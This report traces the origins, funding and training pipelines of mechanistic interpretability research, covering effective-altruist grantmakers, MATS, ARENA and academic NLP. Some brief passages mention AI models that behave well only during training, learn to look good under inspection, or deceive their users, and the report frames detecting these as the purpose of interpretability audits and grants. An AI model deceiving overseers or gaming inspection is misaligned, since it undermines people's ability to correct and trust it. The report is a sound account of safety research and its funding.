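# Mechanistic interpretability beyond effective altruism: who has paid for and run the field since 2023

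## What mechanistic interpretability is and how effective altruists came to be involved

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour through the computations inside it. It is a branch of interpretability, which also includes methods that look only at a network's inputs and outputs. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but they do not write the program that training produces, and no one can understand that program simply by reading it. From around 2021 to 2023, much of the field's money, recruits and discussion came from effective altruists, people in a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Some of them think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Researchers disagree about how far the field ever depended on effective altruists, partly because they disagree about what "mechanistic" means.

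### Inside a network

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the input. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. Weights and activations together are called the model's internals. Anyone with access to them can record every number, change one while the model runs, and see what happens to the output, which neuroscientists can rarely do with a brain. Such a change is called an intervention. Outsiders can intervene freely only on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

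Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token position has its own list of numbers, which starts as a code for the token, and each layer adds something to that list. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the list after layer n as hₙ = h₀ + Σ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), with k running from 1 to n. The Attn terms come from attention heads, components that carry information from one position to another. The MLP terms come from blocks that work on each position separately. Because the layers only add to the list, a researcher can study what a single head contributed. A circuit is a set of such components and their connections that together carry out part of the computation.

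Given the input "ABABA", a good model predicts that B comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads that makes this prediction. The first head, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token into the position after it, so each B carries a record of the A before it. The second head, called the induction head, works at the final A. It attends to the positions whose record matches the current token, which are the two Bs, and raises the probability of B as the next token. Neither head stores facts about A or B in particular, and the circuit works even on random sequences of tokens. A one-layer model cannot implement this circuit because the second head has to read the first head's output.

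Researchers can test this account by intervening on the model. One method, called ablation, is to delete the first head's output. This removes the records, so the model should become less likely to predict B. Another, called activation patching, is to save activations from a run on "ACACA" and paste them into the run on "ABABA". If the account is correct, pasting in the relevant activations should move the prediction towards C.

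Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 attention-head ablations across 34 transformers. They wanted to show that induction heads account for most of a model's in-context learning, its tendency to predict better as a text goes on. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large models. In the large models, the heads appeared and in-context learning jumped during the same narrow stretch of training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, so a third factor could have caused both. A follow-up study, *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, treats the evidence that the heads exist as robust and examines why a model develops several of them, and why they emerge so suddenly.

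### A name chosen against saliency maps

The term is older than the work on language models. It comes from image recognition, where in the late 2010s the usual way to explain a network was a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Many researchers had stopped trusting these maps. Barez and colleagues recall that some of the methods turned out to be insensitive to the network's own parameters, a serious fault in a method meant to explain the network. On a walk with Chris Olah, then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, a senior colleague declared that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah has told the story publicly, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the word, reprints it. He wanted a name that would persuade such sceptics to give the work a second look.

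Olah moved to OpenAI, and in March 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) began a series of articles, known as the Circuits thread, with *Zoom In*. They argued that networks consist of understandable features, that weights join these features into circuits, and that similar circuits occur in different models. One neuron in the image network they studied detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. The word "mechanistic" appears in the essay's contributions note, which dates Olah's first attempts to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" to 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Olah with coining "mechanistic interpretability" and place the phrase's first public use in this series, which ran until April 2021.

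OpenAI paid the salaries of all six people who wrote *Zoom In*. In the acknowledgements, they thank many neuroscientists, including Bruno Olshausen, whose work on sparse coding in the 1990s underlies one of the field's main tools today. They also thank people known for work on AI safety, such as Evan Hubinger and Jacob Steinhardt. So the safety community was involved from the start, alongside neuroscientists.

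In 2021 several of these researchers, by then at the AI company Anthropic, turned from image models to language models. A paper that year by Nelson Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in very small transformers. It also gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, as reverse engineering a transformer's computations much as a programmer might turn a compiled file back into readable source code. A year later, Olsson and colleagues gave safety as the purpose in their opening paragraph, writing that if people understood the structures that produce a model's outputs, they might fix present problems more systematically and anticipate those of stronger models.

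### Why people worried about AI risk took it up

Effective altruists agree on a method more than on a cause. Some give to global health, some to animal welfare, and one part of the movement prioritizes reducing catastrophic risk from AI. This report counts a grantmaker as an effective-altruist funder if its founders set it up within or for the movement, or if it says it chooses grants by the movement's reasoning. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it made most of the relevant grants, appears most often in this history. Many researchers at companies and universities fear an AI catastrophe but would not call themselves effective altruists.

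The case for interpretability as a remedy for AI risk reached this audience largely through Olah. On 1 November 2019 Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, set it out on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation of what Olah believed. It lists four benefits, in Olah's order of importance:

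1. Developers could audit a model before releasing it and throw it away if it had learned something dangerous. Olah's team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network and another had to find the alteration with interpretability tools alone.
2. Engineers could design models by understanding them, where at present they mostly try things and keep what scores well.
3. Trainers could reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer, although this might teach the model to look good under inspection.
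4. People could train a model purely to predict, read its knowledge out of it, and never let it act in the world.

Hubinger also recorded the objection that better understanding would speed up the building of dangerous systems. Olah thought it probably would, but was willing to bet that the benefits outweighed the harm. According to the post, one of the biggest differences between Olah and many others in AI safety was Olah's belief that very strong interpretability was possible at all. Effective altruists had to be persuaded to take up this research programme.

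Two years later, Open Philanthropy took up the argument as a funder. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* invited applications from academics, people in industry and independent researchers. The index page, which Asya Bergal posted as abergal (2021), *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, is dated 28 October 2021 and lists interpretability as one of four research directions. Olah wrote the text on interpretability, which Bergal and Beckstead published on the Alignment Forum as *Interpretability*. He argued that testing and human feedback can deal with faults that somebody foresees, but do little about faults nobody thought to test for, or about a model that behaves well only during training. Software engineers catch unforeseen faults by reading code. Olah compared a network's weights to the machine instructions of a very complicated program. If researchers could turn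 the weights back into understandable algorithms, auditors could read those.

The text acknowledged that the largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered contained about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a language model of the time. It also required that methods be able to discover algorithms no one had anticipated, not rely on prior assumptions about what a network computes, and offer a plausible route to complete understanding, given enough human effort.

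In this episode the funder got the ideas from a researcher in industry, so it is hard to argue that effective altruists invented the agenda. Their money could still shape the field through those conditions. Language researchers had long used probes, small classifiers trained to find some property, such as a word's part of speech, in a model's activations. Because a probe starts from a property the researcher has already chosen, much of the existing research on the internals of language models would have fitted the call badly, whatever its merits.

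Forum posts continued to argue for the field. *Transparency and AGI safety*, for instance, makes the case to longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. From 2021, newcomers could also enter the field through MATS, a training programme in AI alignment research, which the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative supported.

### Two communities, one subject

By then other researchers had been studying the insides of language models for years. In natural language processing (NLP), the study of language by computer, researchers were publishing analyses of linguistic structure inside neural networks by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL's main conference gave the subject its own track. These researchers probed activations,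 mapped attention heads and traced behaviour to single neurons. They also found that such methods could mislead, because without proper controls many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain the split as a historical accident. When Olah chose the word, machine learning research mostly dealt with images. In the 2020 proceedings of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Contrasting circuits with saliency maps made sense in that setting, but much less in NLP, where researchers used saliency maps only occasionally. When the mechanistic researchers moved to language, they mostly did not consult the researchers already working in that field.

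Many of the newcomers had no background in NLP, and some had none in machine learning. They had often entered the field because of arguments that language models posed an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and other blogs, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some in the alignment community opposed publishing at all because they feared it would help people build dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers did not know this work existed, and the newcomers may have interpreted their absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

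Complaints began once the newcomers submitted papers to academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper failed to engage with about five years of directly relevant work. Jacob Andreas referred to the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The clearest example of overlooked work is activation patching. Neel Nanda, who wrote the widely read guide *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, credited the technique to a 2022 paper, known as ROME, on locating and editing facts in a language model, but two groups of NLP researchers had used it on neural networks in 2020. Nanda also classed patching as mechanistic but not ROME, which relies on it. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that by this point the label described a circle of people more than a method.

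The charge of reinvention is fair for particular methods but not for the whole body of work. Most of the complaints are posts on social media, and Saphra and Wiegreffe, who collected them, had both published in the older tradition since 2019. Their paper appeared at BlackboxNLP itself, in November 2024, in proceedings that Belinkov helped to edit. But anybody can check the dates of the 2020 papers on patching, and Saphra and Wiegreffe talked to Olah and Nanda and conceded a good deal to their side. They call the circuits approach novel and crucial within computer vision. They also accept that earlier studies had described attention heads one at a time, and that the work on induction heads went further by explaining how pairs of heads interact.

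Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with making the field popular. Students, grants and free pizza at student societies where people discuss existential risk gave established researchers good reasons to adopt the label, and many did. In 2024 Nanda noted that people who did not seem to identify as effective altruists now used the term, and he was glad to see the field "growing outside of the EA bubble". Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that if opinion in the alignment community turned against mechanistic interpretability, many researchers might leave the field and some generous funding might vanish, but other researchers would probably carry on.

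### How the answer depends on the word

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic", two technical and two cultural. Effective altruism's contribution to the field looks different under each meaning.

| Meaning | What it covers | What it suggests about effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms in a model's intermediate representations | A mixed origin, with activation patching coming from NLP |
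| Broad technical | Any description of a model's internals | A field older than the movement |
| Narrow cultural | Any work by the mechanistic community | Close ties from early on |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, above all on language models | One source of growth among several groups |

Researchers also disagree about the boundaries within this scheme. Some want an even narrower technical definition, under which an explanation must follow the whole causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not qualify, because the two-head circuit does not explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern, or how it gets from attending to the right place to predicting B. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, instead distinguish the field chiefly by its ambition to reverse engineer networks comprehensively and its strong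 motivation towards AI safety. Including that motive in the definition settles part of the question about effective altruism before any grants are examined.

The history in the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues supports another reading, that much of the field never depended on effective altruism. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn representations spread over many neurons, with neurons that encode interpretable features. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman plotted how the internal state of a small language network changed as it read a sentence word by word. Other researchers in the 1990s extracted the rules inside recurrent networks as finite state automata, simple machines that step between a fixed number of states. Barez and colleagues see a similarity between that work and today's search for circuits. They also trace the sparse autoencoder to decades of research on sparse coding.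 A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features that people may be able to interpret. They say the term "mechanistic interpretability" spread because scattered communities converged on it, and they give motives for the research that are unrelated to catastrophe, such as curiosity or the hope of learning something new about chess or Go from a model that plays it well.

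This history is good evidence about where the field's ideas came from but weaker evidence about what the field depends on, since a field with old roots can still owe its present size to recent money. Barez and colleagues' survey counts an analysis as mechanistic only if it engages with a model's internals and supports causal claims through interventions. Elman described what his network did without intervening on it, so his analysis belongs to the field's history only under a looser standard than the survey applies to current work. Saphra is also one of the survey's authors, so its agreement with *Mechanistic?* that the older work deserves more notice is not wholly independent.

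The broad technical meaning nearly guarantees that the field will look independent, and the narrow cultural meaning has the opposite defect. Saphra and Wiegreffe count a paper as mechanistic in the narrow sense if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic community or the alignment community associated with it. Because this rule selects researchers partly by their ties to alignment, it nearly guarantees finding such ties.

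### Four tests of independence

It is more useful to replace the single question with four, each about a kind of support that could in principle disappear while the others remained.

- **Money:** could the research continue if effective-altruist funders stopped paying for it?
- **People:** would enough researchers enter and stay by routes that the movement does not run?
- **Publication venues:** could they get their work read, reviewed and credited without the movement's forums and private workshops?
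- **Choice of research questions:** would they pick broadly the same problems if nobody in the movement had argued for them?

The answers can differ because the four kinds of support can change independently. If a researcher enters the field through MATS and then takes a job at a large technology company, their recruitment depended on effective altruists but their salary no longer does. A university group that has studied attention heads since 2018 might accept a grant from Coefficient Giving and publish the results at BlackboxNLP. The money would then come from the movement, but the people, the venue and quite possibly the research question would not. Some kinds of support also last longer than others. A funder can end a programme within a year or two, while the researchers it trained may work for decades.

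Grant databases and conference proceedings record the field's funding and venues, but its people are harder to classify. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from safety nonprofits such as Apollo Research and FAR AI, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Harvard, MIT and King's College London. These affiliations show where each person worked at the time, but reveal little about how they came to the subject.

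The movement's influence on the choice of questions is the hardest to judge, because no one can observe what researchers would have studied without it. Such influence doesn't require a grant. After Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, researchers inside and outside the company produced a flurry of follow-up work. The survey by Barez and colleagues shows that the tests can give different results for a single document. Most of its authors hold university posts, including in Oxford, Edinburgh and Tel Aviv, and it traces the field's roots to the 1980s and before. Yet it also examines whether understanding how models work makes them safer, the question Olah put to applicants in 2021 in his text for Open Philanthropy.

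## Grants and training programmes paid for by effective-altruist funders

Effective-altruist funders support mechanistic interpretability mainly by giving grants to people who already do the research and by paying for programmes that train newcomers. They spend far more on training. In 2025 Coefficient Giving and the foundation behind it gave about $20 million to one programme, MATS, whose fellows study many kinds of AI safety. Coefficient's larger grants to interpretability laboratories have been around $1 million over two years.

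### How the money reaches a researcher

Most of the money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune began with Facebook. Their foundation, Good Ventures, funds most of what Coefficient Giving recommends. Coefficient usually finds recipients through its own research rather than applications. It gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 through 226 public grants and may give $1 billion in 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers and funders. These figures are best guesses and cover all of AI safety, including policy work. The digest has no separate figure for interpretability.

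Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, designing their giving strategies and recommending where their money should go. It directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) funded individuals and new projects, typically with $5,000 to $200,000. EA Funds, which ran it, reports more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The average grant was about $42,000, roughly a modest one-year stipend for one person. Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, gives budgets to regrantors, who each decide alone how to give the money away, sometimes within days. It made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000.

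The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn using an algorithm called the S-process. Each evaluator ranks the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a 2026 announcement from the LTFF's managers.

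*Financial Transparency*, published by MATS, lists gifts to the programme. The largest entry for 2025 is $11,823,980 on 23 July, which Coefficient Giving gave through the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that holds donors' money and passes it on. The list also includes smaller sums from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund. MATS spent such gifts on stipends, housing and computing time, so one fellow's stipend may combine money from several donors, and the fellow may never learn which ones.

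### Grants to interpretability researchers

The largest of these grants outside David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University went to Harvard. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) recommended $1 million over two years for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas to study how far language models have developed internal models of their users and themselves. Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* dates the award to January 2024.

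Wattenberg and Viégas received a further $110,000 from the Longtermism Fund, on Longview's recommendation. According to Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, Longview's staff looked at the two professors' past work, asked other researchers about it, met the professors, and considered whether their plans would advance the kind of interpretability that might reduce catastrophic risk. Most of the money was for a computing cluster and for graduate students or postdoctoral fellows. Wattenberg and Viégas hoped eventually to build a dashboard showing what an AI system believes about its user and itself. The funder hoped that progress towards it would help developers detect deception.

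Open Philanthropy granted $737,000 over two years to Atticus Geiger's Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, or Pr(AI)²R, for research, open-source course materials on mechanistic interpretability, and a mentorship programme. Geiger did not come to the subject through effective altruism. He was the lead author of one of the two 2020 papers that, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, first applied activation patching to neural networks.

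ARM Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* records a seed grant of $195,000 on 14 April 2023, which helped Rumbelow to create Leap Labs, an organisation that would automate interpretability methods. Rumbelow had a doctorate and several publications in the field, and planned to sell applications of the work so that the business would eventually support the research. Open Philanthropy gave a further $230,000. According to Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research*, a copy of the funder's entry, Open Philanthropy relied primarily on the recommendation of an external technical adviser, and paid in particular for methods that work on any type of model. Such methods may not count as mechanistic under a narrow definition.

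| Awarded | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Jessica Rumbelow | $195,000 | Starting an interpretability organisation | ARM Fund |
| January 2024 | Harvard (Wattenberg and Viégas) | $1,000,000 over two years | Models' representations of users and of themselves | Good Ventures |
| Undated | Harvard (Wattenberg and Viégas) | $110,000 | Computing cluster and junior researchers | Giving What We Can |
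| Undated | Leap Labs | $230,000 | Methods that work on any model | Longterm Wiki |
| Undated | Pr(AI)²R (Geiger) | $737,000 over two years | Research, course materials and mentoring | Open Philanthropy |

These five awards come to about $2.3 million. Two Open Philanthropy grants for Bau's laboratory, *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* ($116,072) and *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)* ($1,095,017), bring the total to about $3.5 million. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that effective-altruist charities had distributed "millions" in such grants, and these figures support that claim. The total is small compared with what the same funders spend on training.

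Some of the money is meant to bring the subject to more people. One grant paid Sincxpress Education to make a mechanistic interpretability course for Udemy, a commercial teaching site, and free videos for YouTube. The funder described mechanistic interpretability as "a field within AI safety", in text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development*. Many of the language researchers who were studying model internals in 2018 would have found that description odd.

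### What the databases omit, and who counts

Public totals are too low, by an amount outsiders cannot determine, because some grants are never made public. Coefficient Giving makes some grants that it does not publish, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* could not establish how much of this money went to AI safety. EA Funds leaves a grant out of its public database when it and the recipient agree that the work needs privacy. Longview's private funds report to their donors.

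Other entries are public but hard to classify by subject. A general grant to a training programme may pay for a dozen interpretability projects even if its entry doesn't mention interpretability. Grants databases also rarely include free computing, although MATS valued the ChatGPT and Codex access it received from OpenAI in March 2026 at $120,000. If Coefficient gives to an organisation that makes its own grants, the same dollars may appear in two databases and be counted twice.

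Coefficient Giving and Longview are fairly clear examples of effective-altruist funders. Coefficient grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator closely associated with the movement's beginnings, and it still invites applications for events related to effective altruism, according to a page copied by Longterm Wiki. Longview recommends grants for Giving What We Can. On a narrow count that includes only these two, effective-altruist funders gave or directed about $460 million to AI safety in 2025.

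A broad count might add Tallinn's fund, Manifund and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. These are borderline cases because their staff and donors overlap with the movement, but Tallinn, for one, has his own priorities, including legal limits on AI and off-switches for it. Adding all three raises the 2025 figure by about 15%, to about $531 million.

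A broad count of effective-altruist funders would also include the Future of Life Institute, which Saphra and Wiegreffe list among effective-altruist charities alongside Open Philanthropy and EA Funds. The institute shares the movement's concern with existential risk and many of its contacts, but it has its own founders and donors and did not begin as a project of the movement, so a narrow count might leave it out. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, also does interpretability research at MIT, which connects it to the field through research as well as funding.

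Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, is not an effective-altruist funder. Its AI portfolio leans more towards beneficial uses and faster progress than towards safety. But its 2026 call for interpretability proposals offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for new methods to detect and mitigate deception by AI models. The notice, *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, appeared on a website for effective altruists. In response, a researcher could propose much the same project that Open Philanthropy might have funded.

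The total depends less on which funders are counted than on whether a share of MATS is counted as interpretability funding. Research grants alone come to a few million dollars over several years, while a share of MATS would exceed that for 2025 alone. If a quarter of the programme's work that year concerned interpretability, its share of the $20 million would be $5 million; if half did, it would be $10 million. MATS reported that 52% of scholars' presentations in the winter of 2023–24 featured interpretability, which makes half plausible for that period. The programme has since added other subjects, so the share in 2025 was probably lower.

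### How MATS and ARENA train people

MATS matches each fellow with an established researcher. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort. According to MATS's review of the selection, a language model first filtered out applicants who clearly fell short and then helped to score the rest. Roughly 600 of them then applied to individual mentors, who ranked the candidates they wanted. About 120 people, or one applicant in 18, received offers.

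MATS says it will give each fellow in its winter 2027 cohort a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing time, and free housing and food. The standard research period lasts around three months. Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS's *Summer 2025* puts the recent acceptance rate for these applications at about 80%. Newcomers can therefore have a supervisor and an income for a short time, as doctoral students do, without being admitted to a university. Among alumni of the first four cohorts who answered a MATS survey, 40% had no degree above a bachelor's and only 20% had a PhD.

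The summer 2024 MATS cohort had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors. MATS lists *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, by Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda, among the cohort's papers. A sparse autoencoder has to limit how many features it uses at once, and an earlier design allowed the same number, k, for every token. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so complicated tokens can use more features and simple ones fewer, while the average stays at k. On two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations better than the earlier design without using more features on average.

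In another project, Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the probes scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that requires more computation scored 0.71. A third group studied small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. They tested their explanation of these networks by converting it into a proof of each network's minimum accuracy. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times faster than checking every input. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful guarantee. These are ordinary technical contributions that a university laboratory might also have produced, and their value does not depend on the reader's views about AI risk.

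ARENA, a course held at the London Initiative for Safe AI, teaches programming and machine learning to people at an earlier stage of their careers who want to work on AI safety. Its eighth course ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. It had an optional week on neural networks, one week on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, one on reinforcement learning, one on evaluating language models, and a final week for projects. The interpretability material now covers linear probes and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another as a model produces an output.

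ARENA's course is small, with 84 participants across its fifth, sixth and seventh rounds (28, 27 and 29 respectively). All of them could study interpretability for a week, which is not enough to make them interpretability researchers. One of ARENA's four criteria for success is how well it integrates participants with the existing AI safety community, so it recruits for that community as well as teaching skills. ARENA depends on grants, and its host also received a general grant from Open Philanthropy in 2025.

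### Neel Nanda's stream

Nobody publishes a count of the interpretability researchers that MATS has trained. The programme had 446 alumni by January 2026, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd. If the 52% share from the winter of 2023–24 held for every cohort, about 230 of them would be interpretability researchers. That figure is more likely an upper limit, because someone can give a presentation that features interpretability without specialising in it.

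Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and also mentors MATS fellows. He has about 50 alumni according to one MATS profile, *Neel Nanda*, and has worked with about 60 scholars according to a newer one of the same title. Few university supervisors could have brought so many people into such a young field. For comparison, Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, described the whole field as having grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

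Google DeepMind employs Nanda, while MATS supports the fellows, mostly with Coefficient's money. If MATS lost its philanthropic funding, Nanda would still have a job and a research team, but could no longer supervise dozens of people whom Google DeepMind does not employ.

Of the 50 junior researchers Nanda had mentored by mid-2025, seven worked at major AI companies, according to Wiblin. That is a high rate for such selective employers. MATS alumni have also started organisations. A scholar from the summer 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. Joseph Bloom, another MATS alumnus, was at Decode in January 2025, according to Sharkey and colleagues. He now heads model transparency at the UK's government-funded AI Security Institute.

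### Where the others went

The broadest claims about alumni come from MATS itself. Ryan Kidd has said that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10% founded safety organisations or teams, among them Apollo Research, which does interpretability. MATS now puts the share working on AI safety at 75% for everyone who graduated before 2026. These figures show that most alumni stay in AI safety, but not how many stay in interpretability or would have entered it anyway.

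Results from smaller surveys are less encouraging. In the survey of the first four cohorts, 49% described their current work as a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Independent researchers have no employer and usually live on grants. MATS later followed up the scholars who took its spring 2024 extension. By that December, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, 17% had not found a job, and 6% worked at technical safety organisations. Most had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of any of them succeeding. The follow-up came after only about five months, so some may have joined one since.

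MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The later analysis covers 106 of these, from the fourth cohort onwards, and 49 of them reported receiving funding after the programme. The share was about 77% in the fourth to sixth cohorts and about 25% in the seventh and eighth. Older alumni had had more time to win grants, so the drop does not prove that newer alumni depend less on grants. The analysts also warn that successful alumni were more likely to answer. The employer figures are harder to use because all 18 respondents from one recent group are listed as working at frontier laboratories, and 94% of the same people as working at AI safety organisations.

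When asked what MATS did for them, people most often mentioned better research or technical skill, with 32 mentions. A stronger CV, professional contacts and a mentor's reference together had 75. Philanthropy therefore pays for an education and, perhaps more importantly, a credential that employers in this small field recognise. Universities already teach the skills but would take longer to replace the contacts.

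It is unknown how many of these people are effective altruists. There appears to be no published survey on the question among interpretability researchers, and the MATS surveys covered jobs, grants and papers. Taking the programme's money is weak evidence that someone shares the movement's beliefs. MATS now looks for applicants well beyond the movement. It advertised its summer 2026 programme on a mailing list for computational linguists, a community that the early mechanistic researchers overlooked.

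### What happened when funding moved

Saphra and Wiegreffe predicted that the field would probably outlive the alignment community's interest in it. Three episodes provide some evidence about that prediction, though none is a clean test.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of effective altruism's largest donors, went bankrupt in November 2022, and its charitable fund stopped making grants. In the same month Open Philanthropy supported MATS's third cohort with three grants totalling $1,538,000, whose text is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*. Open Philanthropy had already paid for the previous cohort in April, which suggests that the November grants were not a rescue prompted by FTX's collapse. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0* shows that it also paid for the fourth cohort, this time from a budget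 for "growing and empowering" the community that works on catastrophic risk. MATS later grew from about 90 scholars in summer 2024 to about 120 in summer 2026, and has moved from two cohorts a year to three.

MATS could expand after the effective-altruist movement lost one large donor because another, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), remained. MATS now depends heavily on it. Coefficient supplied about $4.0 million of the $6.2 million in cash gifts that MATS lists for 2024, or 65%. For 2025, Coefficient and Good Ventures together supplied $20.0 million of $20.9 million, or 96%. The 2024 share may be an underestimate, because another $1.5 million came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had received Open Philanthropy money for an earlier MATS cohort.

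The second episode is the closure of the LTFF in 2026. Its managers said that other funders now made the same kinds of grant, that they had other work they thought more valuable, and that grants to individuals and companies created legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund. None of these reasons was a loss of faith in interpretability. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance was to go to existing applicants and longtermist projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. About $0.9 million more was to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, whose grants are typically below $150,000. An independent researcher who would once have applied to the LTFF can now apply to at least two other places, though the work must still appeal to much the same circle of evaluators.

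The third episode is a change of opinion, and it comes closest to what Saphra and Wiegreffe had in mind. Since mid-2024 Nanda has grown more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand a model more or less completely. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why the DeepMind team now prefers work it can test against concrete safety goals. Fellows in Nanda's stream may now use whatever method suits the problem, including reading the reasoning that a model writes out, which requires no access to its internals. Kidd said in January 2026 that most of the AI safety community's money and people were going into using AI systems to speed up alignment research while keeping those systems under control. Kidd still saw room for ambitious interpretability, because AI labour might do decades of technical work in much less time.

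Funding did not collapse after this change. MATS kept its interpretability mentors and added tracks in policy, security and biosecurity, so interpretability is probably a smaller share of a larger programme. Researchers kept their funding as they moved to new questions. Saphra and Wiegreffe imagined resources disappearing and researchers leaving, but mechanistic work can also decline when researchers keep their grants and change their methods.

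The conditions for the full forecast have not arisen, because available funding has been growing. EA Funds cites an estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending in the United States, and the LTFF's managers say other funders are preparing to spend billions from employees of AI companies. If those donors give through Longview or Coefficient, it will become hard to distinguish the movement's money from the industry's.

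If Coefficient and Good Ventures withdrew and nobody replaced them, MATS would lose all but about $880,000 of its cash gifts, based on 2025 figures. At the current $43,200 per fellow for stipend and computing, that would support about 20 people for one cohort, before housing, offices or staff. In 2025 the programme was taking about 100 fellows twice a year. Independent researchers would be the next most affected, since many have no other income. Geiger's group would lose an average of $368,500 a year and might have to find a university or company to house it. Wattenberg and Viégas would remain professors at Harvard but would lose students and computing time.

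## Google DeepMind's interpretability team

Google pays for the staff and computing power of the team Neel Nanda leads at Google DeepMind, so unlike the MATS fellows, the team does not need philanthropic money. But its members say they do the work to make advanced AI turn out well, which is also what effective-altruist funders want.

### The team and its place in Google

The Language Model Interpretability team is part of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), which Rohin Shah leads. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes ASAT as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI, and names Nanda as the interpretability team's lead. ASAT grew out of two older groups, Alignment and Scalable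 Alignment, according to an earlier job notice, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*.

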